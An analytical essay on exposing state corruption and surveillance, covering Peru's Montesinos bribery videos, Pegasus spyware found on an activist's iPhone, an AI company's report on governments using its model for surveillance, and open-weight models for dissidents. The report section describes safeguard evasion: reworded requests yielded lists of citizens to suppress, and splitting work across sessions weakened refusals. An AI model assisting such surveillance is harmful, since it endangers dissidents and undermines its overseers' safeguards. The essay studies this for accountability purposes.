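The video showed Montesinos giving $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, who had won his seat for the main opposition party and then joined Fujimori's. Nobody has established how the video left Montesinos's office. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, quotes anonymous Peruvian military sources who believed that the CIA had leaked some of the tapes, but they offered no evidence. The video reached Fernando Olivera, a congressman whose party was the second-largest opposition group, and he played it to reporters at a Lima hotel. Someone with access to the SIN, not Canal N, had therefore detected and proved the bribe, and a politician with a public position vouched for the video.

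An earlier attempt had gone differently. *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), the annual survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes an attack on Fabián Salazar, a newspaper columnist, on 24 May 2000. By Salazar's account, a source close to the SIN gave him five videos, which apparently showed Montesinos meeting the heads of two election authorities. Salazar rang his secretary and asked her to go with him to the foreign election observers. Within ten minutes, four men arrived at his office. They tied him up, cut his wrist with a saw to make him name his source, and set the room on fire. He crawled out and later left the country. Pro-government media disputed his story, but CPJ's sources thought the attack was probably about the videos. Montesinos tapped his enemies' telephones, which would explain how the men came so soon after the call.

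Salazar's evidence was like Olivera's and arguably more serious, since it concerned the people running the election, but it didn't reach the public in time to affect the vote. The obvious difference is that Salazar was carrying the tapes to someone else, while Olivera had already assembled the press and Canal N was ready to broadcast.

In September, Montesinos first responded by threatening the owners he had bribed. McMillan and Zoido, drawing on a later reconstruction, quote his warning: "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." Canal N kept showing the video, and the large channels then began to broadcast it too. McMillan and Zoido suspect that by then too many people had seen or heard about it for the others to ignore it. Kouri may have helped by going on television to say that the $15,000 was a personal loan. Besley and Prat's reasoning supports this explanation. Once the story is out,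 a ruler has no reason to pay for silence, and a channel that stays silent loses viewers without being compensated.

One channel was enough to start publicizing the video, but it didn't inform the country by itself. The channels that Montesinos had paid to stay quiet carried the video to most of their viewers. McMillan and Zoido argue that this wide reach lets television ease Weingast's coordination problem.

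### What else brought Fujimori down

Fujimori resigned 67 days after the broadcast. Montesinos fled to Panama in late September, but Panama refused him asylum and he returned in October. CPJ's *Government bans aerial coverage of opposition protests in Lima* (2000) records new demonstrations after his return. On 20 November, Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. Congress, which the opposition now controlled, refused to accept it and declared him morally unfit to hold office. Valentín Paniagua, a moderate, became caretaker president on 22 November.

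The government was already weak when Canal N showed the tape. On 29 February, *El Comercio* had accused Fujimori's coalition of forging more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate. His main opponent, Alejandro Toledo, forced a runoff and then boycotted it, alleging fraud. Protests surrounded Fujimori's inauguration on 28 July. The Organization of American States was overseeing talks between the government and the opposition on a 29-point agenda. When Fujimori and Montesinos announced in August that they had broken up an arms-trafficking ring, local journalists were already investigating the SIN's links with it.

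The company that owned Canal N had exposed a serious fraud, the forged signatures, six months before the video aired. That was at the start of an election campaign, and Fujimori still took office for a third term. The video was more vivid than a newspaper report and much harder to explain away. It also came when far more people had reason to think the government illegitimate. Nobody can tell from this one case how much each difference contributed to his downfall.

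Fujimori's narrow majority in Congress also made him vulnerable. His 51 members and the 12 who had defected to him held 63 of the 120 seats, so losing three would have ended the majority. The video showed how he had obtained it, and anyone else who had changed sides now had to wonder whether another tape existed. The response step therefore needed more than one person, but its most critical part may have needed only a handful of politicians. A president with ninety loyal members might have survived the same broadcast. The talks and the street protests probably made it easier for politicians to leave him, though their effect is harder to trace.

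### Removing the channel

A ruler who can't buy an outlet may be able to take it, as Montesinos had already done once. In 1996 and 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was the Israeli-born businessman Baruch Ivcher, aired reports on drug trafficking in the army, torture inside the SIN and Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that emissaries offered him $19 million for control of his news programme. After he refused, the government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required television owners to have, and a compliant judge handed the channel to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos.

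Demonstrators filled the streets of Lima in response, the US House of Representatives passed a resolution of protest, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it took up the case. McMillan and Zoido think that political damage like this helped give the remaining owners their bargaining power. But the channel broadcast government propaganda for the rest of Fujimori's rule.

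*El Comercio* nearly met the same fate. Two weeks after it reported on the forged signatures, prosecutors accused it of misusing public funds a decade earlier and sought to transfer control to minority shareholders who backed Fujimori. The lead prosecutor withdrew the case on 30 March for lack of evidence. If the case had succeeded, Fujimori's supporters would probably have controlled Canal N as well, six months before the tape appeared. The channel was also vulnerable in other ways. It launched on only one company's cable service, that of the Spanish-owned Telefónica. In April, the election board fined it the equivalent of $84,000 because a guest had quoted opinion polls on air. In May, someone cut the cable to its satellite link during a live broadcast of a Fujimori speech, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

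Russia had a far bigger independent channel than Peru and a much worse outcome. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared that year's parliamentary election results in places with and without its signal. The comparison would be misleading if, for instance, NTV had mainly reached cities that already disliked the government, so the researchers adjusted for measurable differences between places. They found that the remaining variation in reception was close to accidental.

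They estimate that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so it may have worked partly by keeping people at home. These are very large effects for one broadcaster, and the estimates rest on a comparison across a whole country, which isn't possible for Peru. They suggest that a single outlet can influence many voters, but they don't show that it can remove a government. Vladimir Putin, the prime minister at the time of that vote, won the presidency three months later.

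In April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV after a dispute about debts and shares, and installed new managers. Besley and Prat noted in 2006 that state-controlled companies owned every national broadcaster in Russia, although the constitution prohibited censorship. Their formula gives the cost of bribing n independent outlets, and a ruler can avoid that cost by taking outlets over, which reduces n. If only one national channel is independent, the ruler needs to take over only that one. A channel with an audience of a hundred million is also an obvious target, whereas Canal N may have survived partly because Montesinos thought it too small to bother with.

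### What a cheap open model would have changed

Nobody had a capable open-weight model in 2000, so what follows is inference from the record.

An AI model would have done little to help detect the bribery, because suspicions of it were already public. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*, a news report from the day after the broadcast, says that Toledo had accused the government of offering his congressmen $50,000 or more, and had named Kouri. A reporter with a model might have found more signs of corruption by comparing court rulings with the channel owners' business interests, but these would only have added detail to what many Peruvians already believed.

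Proving the bribe required the tape, and no AI model could have taken it from Montesinos's office. AI might even have made the tape less convincing. Video was the most effective kind of evidence in Peru, but AI has made it the easiest kind to dispute. Kouri had to invent a loan because he couldn't deny that he was the man in the video. Today he could call it a fake, and some viewers would believe him because anyone can now generate a convincing video cheaply. Specialists might still authenticate the original, but that would take time, and viewers would have to trust them.

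The best argument for open models from Besley and Prat's mathematics concerns publication. If investigation becomes cheaper, more outlets will find a given story, and the ruler may have to pay six outlets instead of five. If starting an outlet becomes cheaper, there will also be more outlets for the ruler to buy. This helps only if the new outlets reach people. Montesinos was content to let small newspapers print what they liked, and a hundred more with a few thousand readers each might not have changed his mind. A model can write and translate a report, but an outlet still needs a way to distribute it, as Canal N needed a cable network.

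For coordination, the model would have been at least as useful to Montesinos as to his opponents. He had staff watching the channels around the clock to check that the owners kept their side of the bargain. "24 hours they are transcribing for me", he told one owner. He also paid a tabloid $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline, and the tabloids as a group ran hundreds of stories smearing journalists. Software could now do most of this work for very little money. With an open model, he wouldn't have had to worry about a company closing his account. The broadcast helped Peruvians act together because everyone saw the same thing, and a model would have added nothing to that.

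Enforcement depended on members of Congress, and later on the courts. By February 2001, after Fujimori had gone, investigators had more than 2,500 videos, and a team of six judges had been appointed to speed up the viewing (The Washington Times, 2001). Only at this stage could an open model have saved a good deal of work, by transcribing the recordings inside the courthouse and listing the people named in them. More than 1,400 Peruvians eventually faced criminal charges. The cases still had to go before a judiciary that Montesinos had spent years corrupting, and Toledo, who became president in 2001, complained three years later that he had no legal power to reform it.

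## One infected phone and one company's records: exposing state surveillance

In Peru, the proof of the bribes stayed in the intelligence chief's office until somebody took it out. Governments that spy through phones and AI services leave evidence outside their control, because spyware has to run on the victim's phone and an AI model may run on a company's servers. In 2021 researchers found traces of a spyware attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone. In 2026 Anthropic published evidence from its own records that groups linked to China, Iran and Mali had used its AI model, Claude, for surveillance. A small team made each discovery, but neither team could make a government stop.

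### The files that should have deleted themselves

Loujain al-Hathloul, who helped lead the campaign to end Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, spent almost three years in prison. Soon after her release in February 2021, Google emailed her a warning that state-backed hackers had tried to break into her Gmail account. According to a Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld, she feared her iPhone had been targeted too and asked Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to examine it.

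In March 2021 Citizen Lab established that someone had hacked the phone with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to open a link or do anything else. The spyware usually deletes itself afterwards, but this time it malfunctioned and left some files behind. The researchers didn't learn how the attack worked until months later, when they went through a backup of the phone again and found the files.

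*FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) describes 31 files with names ending in ".gif", as if they were ordinary images. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny Photoshop file, and each copy had crashed a program on the phone. The other four were PDFs that exploited an integer overflow in Apple's image software, which happens when a calculation produces a number too big for the memory set aside for it. An attacker who triggered this fault could run other programs on the phone, including Pegasus.

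Two details pointed to NSO. The spyware had incompletely erased its traces from a database of the phone's data use, deleting an entry from one table but leaving the linked entries in another. Citizen Lab had seen that mistake only in Pegasus. The spyware had also used the process name "setframed", which the researchers knew from a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in 2020. They hadn't published the name at the time, so an impostor would have had trouble copying it. This evidence identified the spyware's maker, but Marczak and colleagues did not name the government that had used it.

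The discovery depended on al-Hathloul as well as the laboratory, and she had more to lose than most volunteers. She was still in Saudi Arabia, under a travel ban, and her family says that interrogators had tortured her in prison. Her sister told Reuters that al-Hathloul felt a responsibility to continue because she knew she could change things. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, she valued the benefit to other people very highly. Citizen Lab reduced her risk by leaving her name out of its report, and Reuters identified her five months later.

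Like the side that must hold every front in Clark and Konrad's contest, NSO had to erase its traces on every phone. In 2019 it had used a different flaw, in the messaging service WhatsApp, to attack more than 1,400 phones in two weeks. If one attack in 1,000 left usable files, researchers who examined all 1,400 phones would have a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one set. If only 70 of the phones reached a laboratory, the chance would fall to 7 per cent.

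An open-weight model might help here by letting more people check their own phones. Software could quickly detect that a file labelled as a GIF was really another type of file. The model would have been less useful for tracing the attack to NSO, because that depended on Citizen Lab's private records of earlier cases.

### From one phone to all the others

Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021, and Apple released a software fix six days later. Apple also warned thousands of other users that state-sponsored attackers had targeted them, which it had never done before. The users warned included critics of Thailand's government, human rights activists in El Salvador and at least nine US State Department employees in Uganda.

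So far, the case fits the best-shot rule closely. One team found the flaw, one company fixed it, and people who had never heard of al-Hathloul benefited. But every iPhone remained open to the attack until it had Apple's update.

Updating your own phone isn't always enough, either, because conversations follow Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule and are only as private as the less secure of the two phones. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Deibert (2026), Citizen Lab's director, described how Saudi intelligence had put Pegasus on the phone of a dissident named Abdulaziz. For months, the Saudis could listen to his conversations with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was later murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul.

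The correction didn't end the attacks for good either. In 2019 WhatsApp closed the flaw NSO was using, and in 2020 NSO moved to one in Apple's iMessage. Apple then added a new defence to iMessage, and Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed the 2021 attack to get around it. The earliest signs of that attack date from February 2021, so it worked for about seven months before Apple stopped it.

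Customers could also buy spyware from other companies. Reuters found that a second Israeli company, QuaDream, had exploited the same flaw in Apple's software. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps a spyware market of 435 entities in 42 countries.

### NSO since 2021

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist, a penalty that no laboratory or phone company could have imposed. The listing restricts what American companies may sell to NSO, and officials now refuse licences for such sales by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

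Reuters credits al-Hathloul with helping to turn the tide against NSO, though she was probably one of several causes. WhatsApp had sued NSO in October 2019, well before Citizen Lab saw her phone, and the Pegasus Project, an international group of journalists, had published its findings on the company's customers. Ron Wyden, a US senator who called for further sanctions that December, thought that the hacking of American officials had "moved the needle". Apple's warnings had revealed that hacking, so her phone contributed indirectly to its effect. But a government may well act faster when its own diplomats are among the victims, and most dissidents can't count on that.

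Apple sued NSO in November 2021, using evidence from al-Hathloul's phone, but later dropped the case. Pixel Envy's *NSO Group Banned From Using or Supplying WhatsApp Exploits* calls that decision puzzling. WhatsApp continued its own suit. NSO claimed immunity as a foreign government's agent, but Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) reports that an appeals court rejected the claim. The trial court found for WhatsApp in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages the following year.

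The judge thought the jury's $167 million in punitive damages excessive. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The ban threatened NSO far more than the money did. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and it appealed. *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (MLex, 2025) reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban during the appeal.

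NSO was still in business in 2026. In June, WhatsApp announced that it would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt for again trying to lure WhatsApp users into downloading Pegasus, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026). WhatsApp, which belongs to one of the world's largest technology companies, had already won in court against NSO, but on 30 September another judge dismissed a case that journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, had brought over attacks on their phones. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

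In October, a few weeks before Serbia's parliamentary elections, researchers found Pegasus on the devices of prominent government critics. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) lists a prosecutor and a university rector who supported protesters among the confirmed and suspected targets.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can look for abuse without waiting for a victim to bring in a phone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out on 10 September, has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. It contains ten case studies:

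| Operators | Case studies | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to China | 4 | Files on clergy, dissidents and exiles; daily briefings for officials; recruiting informants |
| Linked to Iran | 4 | Surveillance software, malware and profiles of opponents; one study is mainly about tracking US naval forces |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | 1 | Building a system to monitor the country's mobile phones |
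| Commercial surveillance company | 1 | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such operations are. Several show how much labour AI can save. A Chinese intelligence unit that investigates religious groups once had many teams of analysts, and Anthropic reports that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and checked whether the deception was convincing.

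Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). When a ministry replaces analysts with AI, it has fewer people who might leak a file, but the AI company then holds records that the ministry doesn't control.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all ten cases. It caught the commercial company at the pilot stage, with more than 255 fake social media accounts prepared, and found no evidence that the company had yet used its later tools on real targets. The operator recruiting in Syria had also planned to use large numbers of accounts to report Uyghur journalists abroad for breaking platform rules. The bans came too late to prevent other harm. An Iranian unit in Qom was already using a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time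 tool, to collect the identities of social media users in bulk, and it still had the extension after its Claude accounts were closed.

### What the model refused

Claude's refusals prevented some of this work, but they were inconsistent. Claude turned down several requests from the operator recruiting in Syria, who wanted help with covert interrogation and creating large numbers of fake personas, but it still helped plan the recruitment.

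In a second Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. When the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens to bring under "control". The measures included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Anthropic acknowledges that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

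Claude also refused explicit requests from the Qom unit and a second Iranian unit linked to it for profiling and propaganda, but it fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. It refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian operator, but refused less reliably when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

These failures are understandable, because a list of people to interrogate is plainly sinister, while code that reads names from a web page could serve many honest purposes. A model that handles one request at a time may never receive the context that shows what the code is for. Anthropic's investigators could look across sessions and accounts, which can let a company catch an operation that its model has been helping. But the same access lets the company examine what its users do, which gives activists a reason to avoid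 hosted models too.

### The system that Anthropic could not switch off

The Malian case was the largest and the hardest to stop. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It was designed to cover all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It could collect call records, text messages and voice calls, recognise speakers after they changed SIM cards, and flag people who used encryption. An officer could enter a phone number and receive an AI-written file on its owner. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the subscriber had that requirement removed from the part of the system that wrote the files.

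Claude did the engineering, but the finished system ran on other AI models installed on the service's own computers. Anthropic closed the consultant's account but concedes that this did not affect the platform. It doesn't name the models, but they were very probably open-weight, since developers of closed models seldom hand over copies. Klein told Sabin that other operators had also moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

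This is good evidence for part of the case against open release, because the same independence that would protect an activist from a hostile ministry also protects the ministry.

The case gives less support to the view that closed models are the answer. The consultant used Claude, a closed model, for the hardest work, and its safeguards didn't prevent that. If nobody had published an open model, the consultant could still have built the interception system and its databases with Claude, but would have needed some other model or a staff of analysts for the automated files.

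If the consultant had used an open model for the engineering too, Anthropic would have had no records, and the public might never have heard of Lakana 360. Exposure depended on an official's contractor choosing a service whose provider could monitor his use. Now that Anthropic has published its findings, careful governments have more reason to avoid such services, and better open models will make that easier. AI companies could therefore detect fewer cases even as surveillance increases.

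Relying on the company also means relying on its choice of what to investigate and publish. None of the ten studies concerns an American agency, and outsiders can't check whether that's because there was nothing to find.

### What the Citizen Lab researchers asked for

Three Citizen Lab researchers responded to Anthropic's findings in October with *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), published in the online journal Just Security. Transnational repression is the intimidation and silencing by governments of critics who live abroad. The researchers valued having detailed cases because earlier warnings had mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

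In those cases, the researchers saw AI replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that such work used to require. It turned scattered public information about exiles into files on their contacts, politics, whereabouts and weaknesses. Once the process was partly automated, a few employees could supervise it, and agents could use the results to follow people, coerce them or recruit informants. The researchers noted that Anthropic had not shown that any of this led to a physical attack, that the cases came from one company over a short period, and that Anthropic had limited confidence in some of its attributions.

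They asked AI companies to treat transnational repression as a category of its own and to act in three areas:

- **Disclosure and notification.** Companies should report such operations in a standard form and warn the communities affected, in languages their members understand. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but the people whom a government profiles with Claude may never have used it.
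- **Detection and refusal.** Companies should look for telltale combinations of tasks, such as monitoring someone's social media, locating them, inferring their politics and listing their weaknesses. An operator can easily avoid suspicious words.
- **Preservation of evidence.** Companies should keep the evidence of these operations.

Al-Hathloul's case supports the first request most strongly, since Citizen Lab might never have seen her phone if Google hadn't emailed her. Victims who are warned may go looking for proof. In the case of the ten Chinese citizens, Anthropic describes bans and better detection but doesn't mention any attempt to warn them. A warning from an American company could have put them in danger, and reaching them safely might have been impossible, though exiled communities are easier to reach.

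Looking for combinations of tasks should make rewording less effective, though it will probably flag some journalists and academics with good reasons to combine them. Keeping evidence may not help anyone immediately. The Peruvian tapes became most useful to prosecutors after Fujimori had gone, and records of a banned account could also become useful later.

By 8 November, the anoni.net community had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

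### Whether the governments changed

The blacklist and lawsuits that followed the discovery on al-Hathloul's phone penalised NSO but not whichever government had ordered the attack, partly because the files identified the manufacturer and not its customer. Al-Hathloul was still under a travel ban a year after her release. Even a victim who can name the state responsible has little chance of a remedy. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) summarises an article in which Anstis and Michaelsen attribute this to state immunity, the territorial limits of courts and the geopolitical interests of governments that might otherwise act.

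Authoritarian governments as a group show little sign of having become more cautious. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) finds that they are targeting exiles in more places than ever before. They might have reached even more places without Apple's fix and the blacklist, but nobody can measure how many attacks these prevented. Each exposure at least forces a supplier to find a new flaw, and its customers may lose access to their targets while they wait.

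Anthropic's disclosures are less than three months old, so it is too early to judge their effect, but the early signs are poor. Mali's intelligence service still has its platform, and a Chinese state security bureau had already written its method into a manual that other staff could follow with a different model.

Poland has gone further than most countries in pursuing those responsible. On 3 December 2026, Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that prosecutors had charged nine people in an inquiry into the use of Pegasus for surveillance under an earlier government. The charges came three years after that government lost power in an election. Tusk also alleged that NSO, which supplied Pegasus, had access to the surveillance data. If true, this would make NSO more than a seller of tools, a role it has long denied.

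## One activist with an open model

Anthropic could see what intelligence officers had asked Claude because their requests passed through its servers. A dissident's requests to Claude pass through them too. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a non-profit that supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, thinks activists therefore need models they can run themselves.

Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who is alone at night and has to plan the next day's protest before dawn. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the authorities may find out, because the company can read her queries, governments can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Big AI companies also comply with government requests in some countries to stay in business there. Instead, she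 downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer, so her queries never leave it.

Gladstein's second argument is that closed models exclude billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule, because they generally require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts. He argues that nobody can stop a person from downloading an open model from a website such as Hugging Face.

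These two problems tend to affect different countries. AI companies want to keep India and Thailand as markets, so those governments have some power to demand a user's records. Iran's government has much less, because American AI companies don't officially serve the country. For the same reason, an Iranian activist will struggle to open an account, although the Iranian units that Anthropic caught evidently managed to. A local model helps with both problems.

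A local model doesn't protect the computer it runs on. If the police seize the activist's laptop or infect it with spyware, they can still read what she typed. Gladstein is also too confident about downloads. A censor can block a website, although people can still share a model on a portable drive.

His third argument is that a model lets one person do the work of a staff. He writes that rights activists have plenty of ideas but rarely enough people to carry them out. In an earlier article, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, 2026), he estimates that activists can now create complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. The implied thousandfold cost saving is a round figure from someone who promotes the technology, and a careful comparison might well find a smaller one.

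### What HRF's trainees have built

Until January 2026, HRF's work on AI was mainly about how dictators used it. Then OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became popular. It turns an AI model into a personal agent that can carry out a series of tasks, such as booking travel or contacting people. HRF and the company Finite set up "Agent Camp", an in-person course that teaches activists to use such agents. At the Oslo Freedom Forum in June, HRF also gave leading dissidents several hours on its machines to build whatever they liked.

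By November, HRF had worked with dozens of well-known activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Gladstein lists some of the software that activists have made by describing to an agent what they wanted:

- online museums about political prisoners
- apps that help the families of jailed dissidents
- tools for organising protests more securely
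- ways to communicate when the internet is down

All of these are tools, not changes in government behaviour. An app for prisoners' families might help them find a lawyer sooner, but a judge still decides whether the prisoner is released. Useful evidence would be how many families used the app, or whether protesters who planned with the new tools were arrested less often. The programme is less than a year old, so it may be too early to expect much evidence of this kind.

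The communication software could matter most if it works. Letting people send messages without the internet would reduce the damage from a national shutdown, provided they had installed the software beforehand.

The programme is also weaker evidence for open weights than for AI agents in general. OpenClaw works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as well as with open models such as DeepSeek's. Gladstein calls local AI the "holy grail" but concedes it is still at an early stage, and models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the agents activists need. Some of the trainees' output therefore probably came from hosted models, which carry the exposure he warns about.

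### Planning a protest and filling a square

In Gladstein's story, the dissident finishes her plan, gets the word out before dawn, and "the government is forced to respond". The planning is plausible because a capable model could draft the announcement in several languages, compare routes, and write instructions for anyone the police arrest.

Working alone also makes the plan easier to keep secret. Suppose the plan would otherwise need five organisers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being an informer or letting something slip. The chance that all five keep the secret is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for one organiser. But the police can stop a lone activist with one arrest, whereas four organisers could carry on without the fifth.

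In this example, the model reduces the number of planners from five to one, but it doesn't reduce the number of protesters needed. Suppose that the activist's message reaches 20,000 people, that 3 per cent of them would normally come, and that the government will ignore any crowd smaller than 5,000. She gets 600 people. If better leaflets and a safer route raise the rate to 4 per cent, she gets 800. To reach 5,000, she would need a quarter of the people who saw the message to come, or an audience more than eight times as large at the original 3 per cent.

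For a quarter of them to come, they would have to care about the cause, trust the person calling them out, and expect a crowd big enough to make arrest unlikely. A union or a church can supply some of that trust because its members already know one another. An agent could write a personal message to every recipient, but the police could use an agent to send equally convincing messages cancelling the protest or moving it to the wrong square. Short notice would give the police less time to prepare, but it would also give participants less time to arrange a day off work.

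The government's response may not be a concession, either. If 600 people turn up, it can arrest them.

### What runs on a phone, a laptop and a server

A local model has to fit into the memory of the machine that runs it. The size of a model is the number of its parameters, another word for its weights, and the memory they take up is easy to work out:

Memory in gigabytes (GB) = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

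Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. Users can compress them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory by three-quarters but usually loses some accuracy. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 GB. The Observation Post, an online newsletter, notes that this fits on a single professional graphics card or two consumer ones.

The table applies the formula to several model sizes. The phone and laptop models are typical examples, and the figures exclude the extra memory a model needs while running.

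| Machine | Model size | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 billion | 2 GB |
| Laptop with 32 GB of memory | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Workstation with a 48 GB graphics card | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| Servers, running Amazon's Ergo | about 1 trillion | about 500 GB |
| Servers, running Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

Phones can already run simple chatbots. Gladstein dates the first fully local chatbot on an iPhone to May 2026. Phones can also do some narrow jobs well: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on the phone, with no signal. A laptop model can translate a letter or summarise a report. The workstation's graphics card alone costs several thousand dollars, so an activist who was excluded for lack of a credit card may not be able to afford the hardware either.

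The best open models are too big for any of these machines. Many of them use only some of their parameters for each word they produce. One DeepSeek model uses 37 billion out of 671 billion. This makes them faster, but the machine still needs to store the rest. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the total is $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. Sharing the chips with other users is much cheaper. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much to use as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index.

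Renting a server, however, means relying on a company, which Gladstein wants to avoid. Whoever runs the server may be able to read the activist's queries and the model's answers, and will usually know who paid. Open weights still give the activist a choice of provider, since any company with enough chips can offer the same model. A newspaper or an exile group abroad could also run one server for hundreds of activists at home, who would then have to trust that organisation with their queries. A shared server is a more realistic way for an activist to use the strongest open models in late 2026 than a laptop, but it takes more than one person.

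### How many months behind

Even an activist with access to a large server is using a weaker model than the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a general index. As of 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

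Other measures give longer lags. Barry's October cybersecurity assessment for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, compared 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions, which inflates scores on those tests.

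| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General index, best open model (Raschka) | about 3 months |
| General index, best American open model (Raschka) | about 6 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (forum post) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (forum post) | 8–10 months |

These figures understate the gap. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private. The leading open models also need a server, so someone with only a laptop is further behind than the table shows.

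For many purposes, it hardly matters that open models are a few months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that both can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models do better only on longer work. Most of what the dissident needs done by dawn is shorter than that.

### The objection about chips

Amodei made a broader objection in a post on X in August 2026. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power to build them. Open weights "do help some", he wrote, but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they shift power to whoever has the most chips. He thought these would be roughly the leading AI companies again, and perhaps the hardware makers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he had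 already accepted in July that open models can widen access and give customers more control.

The distribution of chips supports him. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent, including the three where Gladstein's dissident might live. Scott Alexander adds in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it, because they lack the computing power to train a better one. A dissident can therefore keep the model she has without anyone's permission, but she depends on Moonshot or Amazon to publish the next one.

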